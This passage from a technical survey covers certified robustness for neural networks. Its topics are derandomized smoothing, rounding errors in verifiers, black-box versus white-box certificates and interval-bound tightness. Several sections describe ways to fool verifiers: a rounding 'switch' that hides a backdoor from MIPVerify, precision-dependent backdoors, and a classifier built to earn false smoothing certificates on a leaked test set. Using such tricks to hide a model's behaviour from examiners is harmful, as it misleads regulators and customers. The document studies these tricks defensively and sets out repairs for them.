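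They found similar results for a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it matched the random version. These results cover only one kind of attack, so they do not replace the lost certificate.

### Smoothing without sampling

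Derandomized smoothing gives a certificate without sampling error. It uses a noise distribution with so few possible values that the certifier can run f on all of them and count the votes exactly. Levine and Feizi (2021) use this method to certify robustness to ℓ1 attacks in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for $L_1$ Certified Robustness*.

The method hides information about pixel values instead of adding random numbers to them. For each pixel, it divides the number line into intervals of width W, starting from a random offset, and gives the network only the interval that contains the pixel's value. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and W = 10, the whole range usually falls inside one interval, so the network gets no information about that pixel. In about a tenth of cases, a boundary falls inside the range, and the interval shows which side of the boundary the value is on.

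Suppose an attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ. The network's view of that pixel changes only if a boundary falls between the old and new values, which happens for a share |δᵢ|/W of the offsets. Adding this up over all pixels, an attack with total (ℓ1) change d alters what the network sees for at most a share d/W of the offsets. Each class's share of the votes can therefore rise or fall by at most d/W, and the prediction is safe if

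$$d < \frac{W}{2}\,(p_A - p_B).$$

With W = 10 and a lead of 0.6, the certificate covers any total change below 3.

This argument requires each pixel's offset to be uniformly distributed, but the offsets of different pixels don't have to be independent. The certifier can use a single shared offset, shifted by a fixed amount for each pixel. For 8-bit images, the shared offset needs only 255W values, or 2,550 in this example. Running f once for each value gives the exact vote shares, so no confidence bound or α is needed. The deployed classifier runs the same 2,550 cases, so it always gives the same answer to the same image. The certificate covers every altered image whose pixels are also valid 8-bit values.

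Levine and Feizi report larger certificates than earlier ℓ1 smoothing methods, partly because their method avoids the statistical error and partly because the base classifier performs better with this noise. This way of avoiding the error does not carry over directly to Gaussian smoothing, whose ℓ2 bound depends on the joint distribution of the noise over all pixels.

### Rounding errors in deterministic verifiers

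Computers store most real numbers approximately, in a format called floating point. Single precision, the usual format in the experiments below, keeps about seven significant digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Computed from left to right in double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 10²⁰, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

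*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes two ways rounding can make a certificate false. The verifier may make rounding errors in its own calculation, or it may calculate exactly but analyse an ideal network that runs without rounding, whose outputs differ slightly from those of the deployed network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such errors in MIPVerify, the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, and used the verifier to find the permitted input with the smallest margin. They then made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that input until the running network changed its answer. They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five standard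 ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. The results depended heavily on the software. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked for 25 of the 32 images with one fast convolution method and for only 6 with another on the same hardware.

These images were chosen to lie almost exactly on the boundary between robust and non-robust, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often certificates for ordinary images are false. CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds kept it from issuing false certificates here. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN issue false certificates when they designed the network themselves.

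Jin and colleagues attacked ordinary models and unaltered inputs. Their method moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary until it reaches the edge of its certified radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. When they measured the attack's size with ordinary software, the method succeeded on more than half the inputs of random linear classifiers, whose certificates are exact in theory, and on up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. When they required a proven upper bound on the attack's size to lie within the radius, success rates were lower but still above zero. Many of these attacks sit almost exactly on the edge of the certified region, and an error in the thirteenth decimal place seldom matters to a user who picked the radius as a rough measure of safety.

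A dishonest developer can do far more damage by exploiting rounding errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with a neuron that adds a huge number ω, −ω and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside the verifier adds the terms in a different order, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch that the verifier always calculates to be off.

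This switch can hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can trigger this on every image, so the correct adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The huge weights in the simplest version would look suspicious, but spreading them over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights still fooled the verifier in more than 90% of trials.

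Zombori and colleagues also defended against this trick by randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification. This stopped the large weights from cancelling and left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. It permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the altered networks. In one network where the backdoor still worked, the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of test images. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

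### Formally verified code can still issue false certificates

A certifier with exact arithmetic and machine-checked proofs can still issue false certificates, because the network it certifies makes rounding errors. Murray tested such a program, by Tobler and others, which computes Lipschitz certificates with exact fractions. Its bounds are loose, but not always loose enough to cover the network's errors. A simple search found 30 counterexamples for each of three image networks, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, an attack found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

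Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. In single precision, however, rounding the large numbers lost much of the detail in the original values. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the certificates were shown to be false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a clothing-image network and at least 370 for a CIFAR-10 network, about 8% of those issued for the latter.

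Rounding therefore matters most when the person who wants the certificate also supplies the network. The evidence so far suggests that false certificates at useful radii are rare for a network its owner trained in the ordinary way. A regulator judging somebody else's network cannot rely on that evidence. Murray also describes work by Szász and others on backdoors that activate only under a particular numerical precision or order of addition, so a network that behaves well on the examiner's computer may behave badly on the customer's.

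### The same problem in smoothing

Rounding when noise is added to the input can also invalidate smoothing certificates. Voráček and Hein constructed a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs class 1 if the result equals the original input. In exact arithmetic it would always output class 1. In floating point, the result almost always equals the input when the input was made by adding noise to 210/255, but only about 46% of the time when it was made by adding noise to 0, because the last digits of the noisy value depend on the pixel value it started from. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual procedure certifies a radius of about 1.9 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier outputs a different class at 0, only 0.82 away.

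Across thousands of pixels, these small clues add up. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with smoothing certificates of radius 3 for all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images (grouped into two classes), although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could combine this kind of classifier with an ordinary network to make a model that gets false certificates on a leaked test set and behaves normally on everything else.

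Their repair rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid before classification and draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and precomputed probabilities. The probability that any of 100,000 noisy ImageNet images deviates from the correct distribution is then below four in a million. Rounding errors inside the network don't invalidate the guarantee, because the smoothing theorem applies to the function the computer actually evaluates, including its errors. With noise reuse, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and certified accuracy on 500 test images changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

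### Repairs for deterministic certificates

Deterministic verifiers are harder to repair because they have to account for rounding at every step of the network. Jin and colleagues found that the error depends on the data and the model, and that some attacks succeed even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius, so certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary does not reliably fix the problem. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of every calculated range down and the upper end up, so the true value always stays inside. This makes the certifier's own calculation sound, but to cover the deployed network as well, the intervals also have to allow for how that network rounds and orders its sums.

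Jia and Rinard discuss two other ways to handle numerical error. The verifier can avoid it by computing with exact fractions, but the result applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of offered. Alternatively, developers can restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough that rounding to the nearest permitted value removes all numerical error. The verifier's calculations then match the network's exactly, but researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

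Murray's method keeps the ordinary Lipschitz bound and adds a second bound on how much the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere within the certified radius. The margin has to exceed the sum of the two bounds. Running the network more accurately before deployment can tighten the second bound. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks run in single precision.

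| Data | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Sound for the deployed network | Sound, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are large compared with the certified perturbation, so the rounding allowance uses up more of the margin. The size of the network is not the cause, since the same architecture lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters. Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor. In double precision, ensuring soundness causes no loss on any of these networks, but in half precision the method certifies no inputs. This is a limitation because developers often run large networks in 16-bit formats to save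 time and memory.

The competing tool GPUPoly, which implements DeepPoly on graphics processors, also accounts for rounding. Its single-precision analysis proved that 90.46% of MNIST test images were both robust and correctly classified, but it could prove this for at most 0.02% of images on each of four other image networks. Murray's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the program that produced these results is separate, unverified code. Its outputs matched those of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier where the two overlap.

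Most current verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, while PyRAT uses interval arithmetic to protect its own calculations from rounding errors. Even a verifier that models rounding needs the order in which the deployed network performs its additions, and Zombori and colleagues note that on parallel hardware this order can change from one run to the next. The same variation could affect derandomized smoothing, which assumes that f always gives the same answer for the same input.

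## White-box and black-box certificates

Certificates also differ in what the certifier has to know about the model. A white-box certificate uses the model's weights, architecture or training procedure. Interval bound propagation is white-box because it multiplies the network's weight matrices. A black-box, or model-agnostic, certificate uses only the outputs of a base classifier. Randomized smoothing is black-box because its radius formula uses only a count of votes. Gosch and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling a certificate white-box if its designers developed it for a particular model.

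When the same words describe attacks, they refer to what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The two uses are unrelated. A smoothing certificate is black-box, but it covers every input within its radius, including any that a white-box attacker would choose. Li and colleagues note that research on certificates mainly aims to defend against white-box attackers. Conversely, a company can compute a white-box certificate for a network whose weights it never publishes.

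### How the two distinctions combine

White-box and black-box certificates can each be deterministic or probabilistic. Gaussian smoothing, for example, is black-box and probabilistic. The table gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Interval bounds, branch and bound, networks with a known Lipschitz constant | Linear relaxation with sampled neuron ranges |
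| **Black-box** | Derandomized smoothing, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise |

Derandomized smoothing is black-box because it uses only the base classifier's outputs, and deterministic because it counts the votes exactly.

White-box probabilistic certificates are rare, probably because someone who has the weights can calculate a sound bound directly, so sampling is useful only when that bound is too loose. In Li and colleagues' survey of certificates against evasion, every probabilistic method is for smoothed networks, and none is complete.

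*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to tighten the bounds from linear relaxation. Linear relaxation needs a range for each neuron's input, and a wide range gives a loose bound. The method runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set, estimates the ranges from the values it observes, and uses these narrower ranges in the relaxation.

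The paper uses a statistical tolerance limit. If u is a neuron's highest value over 3,000 random inputs, then with about 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of random inputs would push the neuron's value above u. An attacker can choose an input from that 0.1%, so this result alone covers only most perturbations. The paper claims soundness for every input in the perturbation set at the stated confidence level. That claim also requires some limit on how far unsampled inputs can push the value above u.

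Some certificates for very wide networks also belong in this cell. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) proves that flipping a limited number of training labels cannot change a prediction. The guarantee is deterministic for a network of infinite width. The output of a real network whose narrowest layer has w neurons differs from the infinite network's by an amount of order ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The value of ln w/√w shrinks slowly, from about 0.22 at w = 1,000 to 0.014 at w = 1,000,000.

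### Poisoning certificates

Gosch and colleagues classify 16 certificates against poisoning and backdoors, including every white-box one they knew of. The table counts them by approach.

| Approach | Access | Deterministic | Probabilistic | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Black-box | 0 | 2 | Any model whose training is differentially private |
| Randomized smoothing | Black-box | 1 | 4 | A smoothed classifier |
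| Ensemble voting | Black-box | 3 | 1 | An ensemble of classifiers |
| Analysis of one kind of model | White-box | 5 | 0 | Decision trees (2), nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, wide neural networks and support vector machines |

All 11 black-box entries limit the attacker's influence through how the developer sets up training or prediction. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model. Smoothing and ensembles take a vote in which a few altered examples can change only some of the votes or shift the vote shares slightly.

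Four of the five white-box entries concern simple models. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a majority vote among the training examples closest to the input, so it already has the voting structure that a black-box method would have to add. Neural networks are much harder to certify because their weights result from many training steps, each of which depends on the data. Gosch and colleagues list their own certificate, the only white-box entry for neural networks, as deterministic, but like Sabanayagam and colleagues' certificate, it holds only with high probability for a network of finite width.

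Differential privacy is a borderline case between white-box and black-box certification. The certifier does not need the model's weights but must know that the training procedure is private. Smoothing similarly requires the certifier to know exactly how the noise and the vote work. In both cases, only the part of the system inside the known procedure is a black box.

### What the outputs leave open

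A white-box certificate has to hold for only one model, but a black-box certificate has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced the observed outputs. The worst of these classifiers therefore determines the black-box radius. Cohen and colleagues' radius is already tight, so a certifier can improve it only by collecting more information.

A network that always answers "A" has an infinite true radius, but smoothing with σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001 certifies a radius of only 1.91. A linear classifier whose boundary is 1.91 away would also label all 100,000 copies "A" in one run out of a thousand. The certifier cannot rule out that classifier at 99.9% confidence, so it cannot certify a larger radius.

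A verifier with access to the weights can sometimes certify a network immediately. Suppose every weight in the last layer is zero, and the biases are 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so the network always answers "A". Interval bound propagation then gives a score gap with centre 1 and radius 0, whatever the attacker's budget. The Lipschitz constant of the gap is zero, so the certified radius is infinite.

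Access to the weights makes this answer possible but does not guarantee it. An exact method shows that the function x − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 from the section on deterministic certificates is constant, but interval bounds at x = 0 certify only budgets below 0.3.

With Gaussian noise, the certified radius of a constant classifier is finite only because the number of samples is finite. Cohen and colleagues note that the radius goes to infinity as p_A approaches 1, because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space. With other kinds of noise, the radius can stay small even with unlimited samples. Suppose the noise is uniform within an ℓ2 ball of radius r. The samples give no information about the classifier outside this ball, so the certificate must allow for it returning class B everywhere else. If an attacker moves the input, class A is guaranteed only where the old and new balls overlap.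 For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a move of 2.4% of r reduces the overlap to half the ball's volume, so the certified radius of the constant classifier is about 0.024r.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) studies this loss for uniform noise by comparing the vote share that a certificate guarantees after an attack with the lowest share that an attack can cause for that particular classifier. For cone-shaped decision boundaries, the difference grows as the cone becomes narrower. In the extreme case, it approaches its maximum of 1 as the input dimension grows, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing even though the classification task is trivial.

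They also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the share of votes for one class rose when they enlarged the noise ball slightly. They prove that the standard certificate is not optimal at such points. The test indicates that the certificates could often be improved but does not measure by how much.

To remedy this, they propose also running the base classifier under several other noise distributions and using those results only for certification. The vote does not change, so accuracy stays the same. In theory, this can approximate the best possible certificate arbitrarily closely, but the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

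Smoothing also certifies a different classifier from the base one. Suppose a classifier with one input returns "B" between 0.100 and 0.101 and "A" everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, about 99.92% of noisy copies of x = 0 land in class A. If the probabilities are known exactly, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.58 at x = 0, but the base classifier changes its answer at a distance of 0.1.

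### Certifying from queries alone

Someone who has to assess a finished model as it is cannot wrap it in a voting scheme. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study a user who receives a classifier from an untrusted supplier and can only submit inputs and read the labels. The user wants to estimate how often the classifier is wrong or vulnerable to a small change in the input. Ashtiani et al. call a family of classifiers certifiable if, for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of test inputs and queries is enough to estimate this rate with high probability, for every classifier in the family and every data distribution.

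Whether this is possible can depend on the shape of the perturbation set. For linear classifiers with two features and an ℓ1 budget of 1, the set is a diamond with four corners. If all four corners have the same label, so does everything between them. Five queries, one at the input and one at each corner, are therefore enough to tell whether any change within the budget alters the label. For an ℓ2 budget, the set is a disc, which has no corners. The decision boundary may cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points, however many there are. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that linear classifiers are not certifiable in this case.

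The problem becomes solvable if the user accepts a small tolerance γ. The user has to detect every attack of size up to 1 but may also raise the alarm for attacks of size up to 1 + γ. The user can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ. The number of queries grows as 1/√γ, from 23 at a tolerance of 1% to 223 at 0.01%.

Tolerance does not help with every family of classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues consider classifiers that return one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else. The user has almost no chance of querying that point, and so cannot tell from any fixed number of queries whether it lies near a given input. ReLU networks can similarly return a different label in an arbitrarily small region, so a limited number of label queries is not enough to certify an arbitrary neural network.

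The successful cases rely on a witness set, Ashtiani and colleagues' term for a set of points whose labels reveal whether an input is vulnerable. The input and the four corners of the diamond form such a set for linear classifiers. But the user has to know that the classifier is linear, which is already information about its architecture.

Smoothing avoids the impossibility by replacing the classifier with an average over noise, which removes the influence of very small regions whatever the base classifier is. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that makes this precise: if p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that land in a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The noise therefore puts a known limit on the smoothed classifier's sensitivity, as constraining the weights does for a Lipschitz network.

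### Gray-box certificates

A gray-box certificate uses some knowledge of the model in addition to its outputs. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) provides one for graph neural networks. In each layer, every node receives messages computed from its neighbours' features. A paper's predicted class in a two-layer network that classifies papers in a citation graph therefore depends only on papers at most two links away.

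The attacker controls up to ρ nodes and can change all their features arbitrarily. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over random copies of the graph, in which it deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all the features of each node with probability p_a. The attacker can influence a vote only if a message from at least one controlled node reaches the target. If this happens with probability at most Δ, each class's vote share can change by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if

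$$p_A - \Delta > p_B + \Delta.$$

If a controlled node has a single path of q edges to the target, its message arrives with probability (1 − p_d)^q(1 − p_a). Scholten and colleagues use p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794 in one experiment, which gives 14.2% for a direct neighbour and 9.8% for a node two links away. If the top class gets 90% of the votes and a rival gets 10%, Δ must be below 0.4. The certificate then covers three controlled neighbours, or four controlled nodes two links away, provided each has a single path to the target. A certifier that ignored the graph and relied only on the masking would cover two nodes at any distance.

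On a citation network of 2,810 papers, these certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 samples, which took 17 seconds plus 8 seconds of preparation. An earlier black-box certificate by Bojchevski and others used a million samples, took up to 25 minutes and covered changes to only a few individual features in the whole graph. The new method needs fewer samples partly because of a limitation. Once Δ reaches 0.5, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction, so more samples soon stop helping.

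The method works for any message-passing network, whereas Scholten and colleagues cite a white-box certificate that covers only one graph architecture. But the method requires knowledge of the graph, and an attacker who can insert edges can create paths that the calculation did not include.

Other gray-box methods use different facts about the model:

- Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use invariances. If a classifier of three-dimensional objects gives the same answer however the object is rotated, a certificate for small changes also covers those changes combined with any rotation. Without that knowledge, a large rotation would count as a large change and fall outside the radius.
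- *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the slope of the smoothed class probability as well as its value. The worst-case classifier in Cohen and colleagues' argument is linear, which gives the steepest possible slope, so a measured slope below that rules it out and allows a larger radius. Scholten and colleagues count gradient-based methods as gray-box, although a certifier can estimate this slope from the base classifier's outputs.
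- *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a limit on how quickly the base network's scores can change near the input.

### Where each kind is useful

The main practical advantage of black-box certificates is that they can be applied to new architectures unchanged, whereas white-box methods often need new mathematics for new components. For example, Brau and colleagues point out that networks built from standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, but they make an exception for attention layers, which are central to language models.

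Black-box certificates can also cover closed models. A customer who can only send inputs to a supplier's model can add the noise and count the votes without the supplier's help. A certificate may take 100,000 queries, which may be expensive. The model also has to classify noisy inputs well, and the certificate no longer applies if the supplier changes the model.

White-box certificates can apply directly to the deployed network, with no noise or voting. Brau and colleagues argue that the computation needed for voting and the probabilistic guarantee strongly hinder the use of smoothing, and that networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant avoid both problems.

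Exact white-box certificates also allow fair comparisons between architectures. Suppose a method certifies 60% of one network's predictions and 50% of another's. If the method is exact, the first network is more robust on that test set, but if it is incomplete, the gap may only reflect a looser bound for the second network. Sabanayagam and colleagues give this as a reason why existing smoothing and voting certificates cannot show how particular architectural choices affect robustness to poisoning. The same objection applies to loose white-box methods such as interval bounds, so comparing architectures requires an exact certificate, or at least evidence that the bound is about equally tight for both networks.

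## What certificates show about the design of trained networks

A white-box certificate can be evidence about a network's design as well as about its predictions. But as the previous section noted, a gap in certified accuracy between two architectures shows a difference in robustness only if the verifier is exact or about equally tight for both. To separate robustness from tightness, let R be a network's true robust accuracy, C its certified accuracy, and U the share of test inputs on which the network is correct and robust but the verifier fails to prove it. Then C = R − U, and for two networks

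$$C_1 - C_2 = (R_1 - R_2) - (U_1 - U_2).$$

With an exact verifier, U is zero for both networks and the second bracket vanishes. With an incomplete verifier, it can outweigh the first.

### How an incomplete bound can reverse a ranking

Results from Tjeng and colleagues include such a case. They verified two convolutional networks (networks whose layers slide small filters across the image) for MNIST under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The small network has 4,804 ReLUs and the large one 48,064. Both were trained with a form of certified training that minimises a linear-relaxation bound. The table gives percentages of test images.

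| Network | Certified by linear relaxation | Certified by mixed-integer search | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.97 | 74.21 | 77.30 |
| Large | 58.02 | 75.81 | 80.30 |

The small network is almost 7 points ahead under linear relaxation. The large network is at least 1.6 points ahead under mixed-integer search, which decided every image for the small network and all but 0.07% for the large one. The share of all test images on which the network is robust but the relaxation failed to prove it (U in the formula above) was about 9% for the small network and 18% for the large one. Tjeng and colleagues do not mention this reversal, but it follows from the error rates they report.

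An attack can sometimes help show which of two networks is more robust without an exact verifier. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so if one network's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, the first is more robust on that test set. Here, relaxation gives the lower bound and PGD the upper bound, and the two networks' ranges are 64.97–77.30% and 58.02–80.30%. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which network is more robust.

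PGD happened to rank these two networks correctly, but attacks miss more on some networks than on others. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact search on four small networks, each trained and tested with its own budget. PGD underestimated the error by 0.27 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. It failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the permitted set. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have its adversarial examples near that edge.

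Incomplete bounds can also be biased against particular designs. On two tiny MNIST networks with ordinary training, one with two hidden layers and one with three, the best incomplete methods certified less than half the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. The shortfall was larger for the deeper network, so anyone who used those bounds to study depth would underestimate the robustness of deep networks.

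Two trained networks usually differ in more than their architecture, so even an exact comparison between them does not isolate its effect. Tjeng and colleagues trained the small network in the table using published code and took the large one from the group that had developed the training method. The large network's lead could come from its architecture, other training settings or a lucky random start. To attribute the lead to architecture, a researcher would have to train several copies of each design in the same way, vary one design choice at a time and verify every copy exactly.

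### Why smoothing cannot isolate an architectural choice

Smoothing certificates have a similar problem, and more computation does not remove it, because the certified radius depends only on the vote shares.

Suppose two classifiers, each with one input, are smoothed with σ = 1 and tested at x = 0. The first returns class A for every input above −0.1. The second, from the section on smoothing, returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A elsewhere. Both return class A on about 54% of noisy copies, so both get a certified radius of 0.1. That is the true radius for the first, but no attack can change the smoothed prediction of the second. If the two classifiers had come from different architectures, their certificates would not show the difference, and taking more samples would only measure the 54% more precisely.

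A further difficulty is that a network gets large smoothing certificates by classifying noisy images consistently, which depends on both its architecture and how its developer trained it to handle noise. A design choice that makes the network more robust without noise may not affect the vote, while one that helps only with noisy images will raise certified accuracy. The comparison identifies which network gets the larger guarantee when used with a vote, but it does not show how robust either network is without one.

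### What makes a trained network easy to verify

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In every case, they found more adversarial examples than PGD and certified more images than the best earlier method for which they had a figure. They obtained exact error rates for five combinations. For the other six, some images reached the 20-minute limit, so they could only bound the true error. The table shows the five MNIST networks tested with a budget of 0.1. A ReLU is undetermined if the verifier cannot prove in advance that it stays active or inactive throughout the perturbation set.

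| Network and training | ReLUs | Undetermined, on average | Rival classes ruled out in advance, of 9 | Mean time per image | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified (linear relaxation) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional, certified (linear relaxation) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
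| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| One hidden layer of 500, certified (semidefinite relaxation) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took about 39 times as long to verify. It is unclear which is more robust, because one network's figure of 4.38% falls within the other's range of 4.21–7.21%. The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs, but almost 60% of them are undetermined and the verifier could not rule out any rival class in advance. In these results, training affected the difficulty of verification at least as much as size did.

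Tjeng and colleagues suggest that training for robustness makes neurons more likely to stay either active or inactive throughout the perturbation set. In the small network with certified training, the number of undetermined ReLUs, those that can switch between the two states within the set, rises sharply once the perturbation budget exceeds 0.102, just above the 0.1 used in training. They saw no such jump in the two networks with fully connected layers, so certified training had apparently fitted the small network's internal behaviour closely to its training budget.

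A network can also become easier to verify without becoming more robust. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero, then scaled up the remaining weights. Ordinary test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, while certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. Most of that rise came from images that had previously reached the time limit, whose share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The share of images with a known adversarial example rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. The true robust accuracy was therefore between 69.19% and 85.64% before the change and between 81.74% and 84.97% after it, so the sparser network may be slightly less robust.

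### Measuring the looseness of interval bounds

Mao and colleagues measured directly how much of the true robustness interval bounds can miss, and how this depends on the network's design. They began with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. If W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ᴸ⁾ are the weight matrices and every input can move by ε, the smallest box that contains all the possible outputs has the radius

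$$r^{*} = \left|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\right| \varepsilon,$$

while interval bound propagation, which works one layer at a time, gives

$$r^{\dagger} = \left|W^{(L)}\right| \cdots \left|W^{(1)}\right| \varepsilon.$$

Propagation tightness is the ratio τ = r*/r†, calculated separately for each output. It is 1 if the interval bounds are exact and close to 0 if they are very loose.

For example, take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and let both first-layer weights be 1. The second-layer weights then determine the tightness:

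| Second-layer weights | True radius | Interval radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | \|1 − 1\|ε = 0 | (1 + 1)ε = 2ε | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | \|1 − 0.5\|ε = 0.5ε | (1 + 0.5)ε = 1.5ε | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | \|1 + 1\|ε = 2ε | (1 + 1)ε = 2ε | 1 |

If the output is the score gap between two classes, tightness is also the fraction of the true certified radius that interval bounds recover. Suppose the gap is 0.6 and the second-layer weights are (1, −0.5). An exact method then certifies every budget below 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, while interval bounds certify only those below 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

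High tightness does not mean high robustness. The network with weights (1, −1) has tightness 0 even though its output never changes and no attack can succeed, while the network with weights (1, 1) has tightness 1 and the most sensitive output of the three. The (1, −1) network also computes the same function as a single layer with weight 0, for which interval bounds are exact. Interval certificates therefore depend on how a function is divided into layers, whereas the result of an exact method depends only on the function.

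Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network has a tightness of 1 for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths through the hidden layer push the output in the same direction, so that none cancel. This severely restricts networks with no zero weights. If the first output rises with both of two inputs and the second output rises with the first input, the second output must also rise with the second input. The network therefore cannot compute the sum of two inputs at one output and their difference at another. In a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the signs of only 19 of the 100 overall input-output effects can be chosen freely. Zero weights relax the restriction, because a hidden neuron that receives only one input has nothing to cancel.

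For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues define a local version. Very small changes to an input leave the same neurons active, so the network is linear near that input and the same formula applies to the active neurons alone. On a small MNIST network, the local value was within 0.5% of the exact one for budgets up to 0.05 and within about 2.2% at 0.1. Mao and colleagues have since formalised all their theoretical results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

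### Width, depth and interval training

In an untrained two-layer linear network, each output is the sum of one randomly weighted term per hidden neuron. Because the terms have random signs, they partly cancel, so with n hidden neurons their sum grows as √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows as n. Mao and colleagues calculate that the tightness is about 1.25/√n, or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons, regardless of the scale of the random weights. For two-layer ReLU networks, it is about √2 times as large. Each further pair of layers multiplies the upper limit by the two-layer value, so a six-layer linear network with 500 neurons in every hidden layer has a tightness of at most about 0.0002.

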